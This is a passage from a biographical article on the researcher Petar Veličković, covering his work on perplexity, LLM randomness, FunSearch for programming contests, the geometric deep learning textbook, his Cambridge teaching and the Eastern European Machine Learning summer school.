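The proof shows that such failures exist for long enough strings, but not how common they are. Results from another small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, followed the predicted trend but were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop copying early.

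Perplexity can also mislead on short answers, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60 per cent. Its log-perplexity is 0.67. A second model is right 80 per cent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent, so its log-perplexity is 0.93. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would mean choosing the less accurate one.

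To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved about 50 versions of it during training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity tended strongly to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment tested one small model on one task, so it supports caution about perplexity on unfamiliar inputs but gives little basis for estimating how often perplexity misleads.

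The second paper, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models can make random choices with given probabilities. Veličković was one of its six authors. In one test, a model had to choose which of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. An attacker who knows how often the model checks each server will target the one it checks least. If the choices were truly equal, the attack would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Given the choices three Gemini models made over 1,024 separate requests, it would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

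The models interpreted the task correctly and often described the right distribution, but their answers didn't follow it. When asked for random numbers, they gave 7 and 42 too often. Part of the bias seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the finished version of Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66 per cent, while the version before post-training gave each digit between 5 and 14 per cent.

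Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) independently found much the same in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When they requested each number separately, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution.

The models fail specifically at producing randomness. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random number, the larger models could correctly use it to make a choice with the required probabilities. Letting models write and run code also helped, but only if the code started its random number generator from a different value each time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this when told to, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes did not. The team suggested giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between requests.

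### Contests, code and proofs

In Veličković's best-known work on programming contests, the algorithm runs outside the network. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) applied DeepMind's FunSearch to Hash Code, a former Google contest for teams of two to four. There is no known fast way to find the best answers to its problems, such as scheduling self-driving cars, so teams scored points for good ones.

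The researchers wrote an ordinary program that builds a solution one choice at a time, using a short scoring function to rank the options at each step. FunSearch then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rewrite that function repeatedly, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. It ran each version and gave the best ones back to the model to improve.

The results would have placed in the top 1 per cent in all eight qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022 and beaten the best human team in five. None of the researchers' programs reached the top 1 per cent without the evolved functions. The abstract of Veličković's talk at MERL (2025), Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory, calls this the first known top-tier result in competitive programming with AI assistance.

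The comparison with human teams isn't quite even. The researchers worked after the contests, and their best results took longer than the four hours that teams had. If they had limited the search to two hours, leaving two to write the program, they would still have qualified for the final in six of the eight years. The model may have seen Hash Code solutions in training. The researchers considered this unlikely to explain the results, since the model received no description of the problems and most of the best functions took at least 10 to 30 successive improvements.

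In the same paper they wrote that AI would need further breakthroughs to match the best humans in conventional contests, where a program must be exactly right. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had performed at gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, the university contest for which Veličković once coached Cambridge's teams. AI Singapore's *Gemini achieves gold-level performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025), a repost of the announcement, lists him among many leads and key contributors but doesn't describe his role.

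Results like these limit what anyone can infer from the softmax theorem. The theorem describes attention over one long input, but a system can avoid processing the whole input at once. To find the largest of 16,384 numbers, for example, it could compare them in groups of 16, then compare the winners the same way, finishing in four rounds. If it chose correctly 98.6 per cent of the time in each round, it would find the maximum over 94 per cent of the time. It could also write a one-line program that finds the maximum every time.

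Mathematics offers stronger evidence. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This is a conjecture from the late 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check line by line.

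The same post describes an advance on a problem from the CLRS benchmark. Two of the benchmark's 30 algorithms find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every node in a graph. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that does this without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Researchers had sought such a method for decades, and the three credited AI with the main ideas. A network's failure to execute an algorithm reliably in its weights is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger system can discover one.

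### Views on reasoning and reliability

Veličković's published views on general intelligence mostly concern reasoning, and he has usually expressed them with co-authors. In 2021 he and Blundell described the kind of generalisation algorithms achieve as "far out of the reach of current machine learning methods". The 2022 CLRS paper argues that any general reasoning system would probably need to be able to reproduce the classical algorithms, and that learning all of them properly would be a major step towards building one. The 2026 proofs don't refute this, since a system might reproduce an algorithm by writing it as code, but they weaken the case for training networks on the algorithms first.

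He has favoured outside checks on factual reliability over trust in a model's own output. The Hash Code paper presents FunSearch's automatic evaluator as a safeguard against language models making things up. In January 2026 he and his co-authors urged care in using perplexity where accuracy can't be measured directly, and said they had no replacement to offer. No public statement by him on the dangers of advanced AI was found.

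## Textbook, Cambridge teaching and summer schools

Graph networks, image networks and language models developed largely in separate fields, and researchers often reinvented an idea under a new name. In 2021 Veličković, Michael Bronstein, Joan Bruna and Taco Cohen published *Geometric Deep Learning*, a book-length draft that derives these designs from the single principle that a network should respect the symmetries of its data. They modelled their approach on the mathematician Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme of 1872, which organised geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged. They have since been turning the draft into a textbook.

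### Symmetry and equivariance

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves an object essentially the same. A molecule is still the same molecule after a rotation, and a graph is still the same graph after someone renumbers its nodes. A network f is equivariant if, for every input x and every symmetry g,

f(gx) = g f(x)

In other words, transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. If transforming the input doesn't change the output, so that f(gx) = f(x), the network is invariant.

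Suppose a graph has three nodes in a row, with links 1–2 and 2–3 and the values 5, 1 and 2. A very simple graph layer replaces each node's value with the sum of its own value and its neighbours' values. If the nodes are renumbered so that node 1 becomes node 2, node 2 becomes node 3 and node 3 becomes node 1, the links move with them.

| | Links | Values at nodes 1, 2, 3 | Output at nodes 1, 2, 3 |
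|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1–2, 2–3 | 5, 1, 2 | 6, 8, 3 |
| Renumbered | 2–3, 1–3 | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 6, 8 |

Renumbering the original output 6, 8, 3 in the same way also gives 3, 6, 8, so the layer is equivariant. If X is the list of values, A the table of links and P the matrix that reorders the nodes, the general rule is

f(PX, PAPᵀ) = P f(X, A)

A network with a separate weight for each position fails this test. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, it would compute 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 for the original graph and 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 for the renumbered one. It would have to learn from examples that the two are the same graph, but a graph of ten nodes has 3,628,800 possible numberings, too many for examples to cover. The outputs of the equivariant layer add up to 17 under either numbering. Because this total is invariant, it suits questions about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

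Symmetry also reduces the number of weights to learn. A linear layer that turns three numbers into three new ones has nine weights, one for each pair of input and output. Suppose each number describes one item in a set with no order and no links. Swapping two items must then swap their outputs and change nothing else. This requires the three weights from an item to itself to be equal, and the six weights between different items to be equal, so the layer has only two weights to learn.

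The pixels of an image have a fixed arrangement, so the relevant symmetry is a shift of the whole image. A linear layer that is equivariant to shifts must use the same weight for every pair of pixels separated by the same distance in the same direction, which makes it the convolution used in image networks. At the borders, this holds exactly only if the image wraps around. Image networks and graph networks therefore follow from the same equation with different choices of g. A Transformer is a graph network with attention in which every word is linked to every other word. Because such a network ignores order, it needs extra information about each word's position.

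Veličković gave The Recursive the example of a molecule whose atoms have coordinates in space. Rotating the molecule doesn't affect whether it could treat a disease, so a network that predicts this should be invariant to rotation. But the forces on its atoms rotate with it, so a network that predicts forces should be equivariant. He also described AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a geometric deep learning model.

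The scheme rules out many bad designs but leaves many to choose from. The graph convolutional network, the graph attention network and GATv2 are all equivariant to renumbering the nodes, so this symmetry can't explain why one does better than another. Equivariance also doesn't ensure that a network will work on larger inputs, as the poor results with 64 nodes on the CLRS benchmark showed. In the football project, building in the pitch's symmetry improved the shot predictions only modestly, even though the dataset was small enough for built-in knowledge to matter.

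### From draft to textbook

The 2021 draft covered five "Gs": grids, groups (complete collections of symmetries), graphs, geodesics and gauges. Geodesics are shortest paths on curved surfaces, and gauges are choices of local reference directions on those surfaces. The later version replaces geodesics with geometric graphs, whose nodes have positions in space, like the atoms in a molecule.

The authors' website, *GDL Book*, has nine draft chapters. The first four cover the foundations, and the next four cover graphs, grids, groups and geometric graphs. The ninth, "Further Beyond", accompanies Cambridge lectures on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures and the maps between them fit together. Unlike symmetries, which always have an inverse, the steps that category theory describes can be irreversible, such as sorting a list and discarding its original order. The subject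 suits Veličković because many steps in algorithms lose information.

Joan Bruna lists the book on his home page as a 2023 MIT Press title, but the book's own website gives 2026 for the final version. The authors say the draft chapters will stay online for free. Master's courses at Oxford and Cambridge already use the material.

### Teaching at Cambridge

Veličković has taught the Cambridge course with Pietro Liò, his former doctoral supervisor, since at least the 2021–22 academic year. The university's course listing, *Representation Learning on Graphs and Networks*, names both as principal lecturers of what was then a 16-hour course for up to 30 students. Veličković probably became an Affiliated Lecturer around that time, although the listing doesn't date the appointment.

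The University of Cambridge's *Geometric Deep Learning* listing for 2023–24 shows a new title, a broader syllabus and a limit of 50 students. By 2025–26 the limit had fallen to 20, and student presentations had replaced four of the 12 hours of lectures. The university is not offering the course in 2026–27.

Students take the course in the spring, either in a one-year master's degree or in the fourth year of the computer science degree. In the 2025–26 version, they begin with the mathematics of symmetry and then compare convolutional, attentional and message-passing graph networks.

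The course also covers what these networks can't do. For example, if all nodes start with the same features, an ordinary graph network can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both has two neighbours. The course includes rewiring, which means choosing new links when the data have no graph or an unhelpful one.

Students earn 70 per cent of the mark for a talk, a 2,000-word report and code based on a recent research paper. They have to implement something themselves, for instance by trying to reproduce the paper's results. The remaining 30 per cent is for practical exercises in programming and proof.

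As a doctoral student, Veličković lectured on algorithms at Cambridge and on deep learning at University College London, and designed a practical class on neural networks for a Cambridge master's course. On his old department page, he listed 12 student projects between 2016 and 2019 that he had supervised or was about to supervise. He was not the official supervisor for half of them, mainly because of the rules on who could supervise master's projects, but he contributed substantially to their supervision.

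Seven of the 12 students had written a paper with him by late 2018. They include Cătălina Cangea and Andreea Deac, whose papers his thesis drew on, and Ioana Bica, who worked on combining several kinds of molecular data. Deac later led a 2021 paper with Veličković, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected as a spotlight presentation.

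### The Belgrade seminar and the summer school

In 2015 Veličković started a computer science seminar at Belgrade's Mathematical Grammar School with Andrej Ivašković and Miloš Stanojević, who had also worked on the epidemic simulator Viral. For one week each school year, it introduced about 20 gifted pupils to subjects outside the usual curriculum. He lectured on topics including DNA analysis, neural networks, electronic trading and how to write an emulator for Nintendo's Game Boy handheld console. Serbian national television covered the seminar twice.

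He helped to organise it until April 2018, and his years on the national informatics committee overlapped with it almost exactly. Together, the two roles covered competitive programming and the wider field that Veličković himself had discovered only later.

Veličković told The Recursive that the Balkans have plenty of raw talent, especially in mathematics, but that students there get fewer opportunities and less encouragement to look for them. He thought the region could build language models for its own languages, as well as systems for farming or for forecasting electricity use. Biotechnology appealed to him because he thought a clever solution often matters more in that field than having the most computing power.

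The Eastern European Machine Learning summer school (EEML) tries to provide some of the missing opportunities. Doina Precup, Razvan Pascanu and Viorica Patraucean, three Romanian researchers at DeepMind, founded it in 2018, according to ESET's *Students from all over the world can apply for machine learning summer* (2023). The school is held in different cities and combines lectures with practical classes and poster sessions, where participants present their own work. It aims to widen access to AI education and research, and to connect researchers in the region with one another and with colleagues elsewhere.

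Patraucean (2025) announced in *Eastern European Machine Learning summer school* that the 2025 school in Sarajevo would charge students 100 euros, academics 150 and people from industry 400. The fee covered most meals but not travel or accommodation. Participants who couldn't afford to attend could apply for a grant towards the fee, travel and accommodation. According to EEML's *FAQ* for the 2024 school, the organisers awarded such grants only on financial need, not merit.

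Applicants can come from any country and don't have to be students. The organisers assess their interest in machine learning and knowledge of it, and in 2024 they favoured people who had not attended before. They welcome beginners in their calls for applications, but in their 2024 guidance they expected some knowledge of programming, linear algebra, probability and general machine learning.

The school has grown quickly. The 2023 school in Košice, Slovakia, had 160 students from 41 countries, according to ESET's *The Summer School has brought world-class expertise in Artificial Intelligence to Košice* (2023). For the 2026 school in Cetinje, Montenegro, Oikon (2026), a Croatian environmental consultancy that sent an employee, reported 2,656 applications from 135 countries for about 290 places, or roughly nine applications per place. HPC Montenegro, a supercomputing centre and partner of the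 school, estimated that about half of the participants came from Eastern Europe.

These figures show strong demand but only weakly support Veličković's argument about the region. Applications came from all over the world, and neither organisation said how many were from Eastern Europe. The figures also can't show whether talented students there fail to apply because nobody encourages them.

Veličković probably became an organiser in 2023 or 2024. The calls for applications from Pascanu (2020), Patraucean (2021) and Pascanu (2022) list the organisers, and he is not among them. Patraucean's (2024) call for Novi Sad lists him as both an organiser and a speaker, and Deac and Bica as speakers. He appears again as an organiser for Sarajevo. His role in the Cetinje school is unconfirmed because neither Oikon nor HPC Montenegro named its organisers.

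### Honours

Veličković won his first prize from Cambridge's computer science department, the Wiseman Award, in 2017 for supervising coursework and student projects and for developing and running practical classes. Trinity College had made him a Senior Scholar in 2014, while he was an undergraduate.

Veličković is a Scholar in the geometric deep learning programme of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. His University of Cambridge profile lists this position and also names him as an Associate of Clare Hall, a college of the university.

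On his home page, Petar Veličković reports a best paper award for *Expander Graph Propagation* from a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on graph learning. The paper concerns the rewiring problem from his course. In a large graph, information may need many updates to travel between distant nodes, and it can get lost where many routes pass through a few links. An expander graph has few links per node but short routes between all nodes. Passing messages along both an expander graph and the original graph lets distant nodes exchange information in fewer steps.
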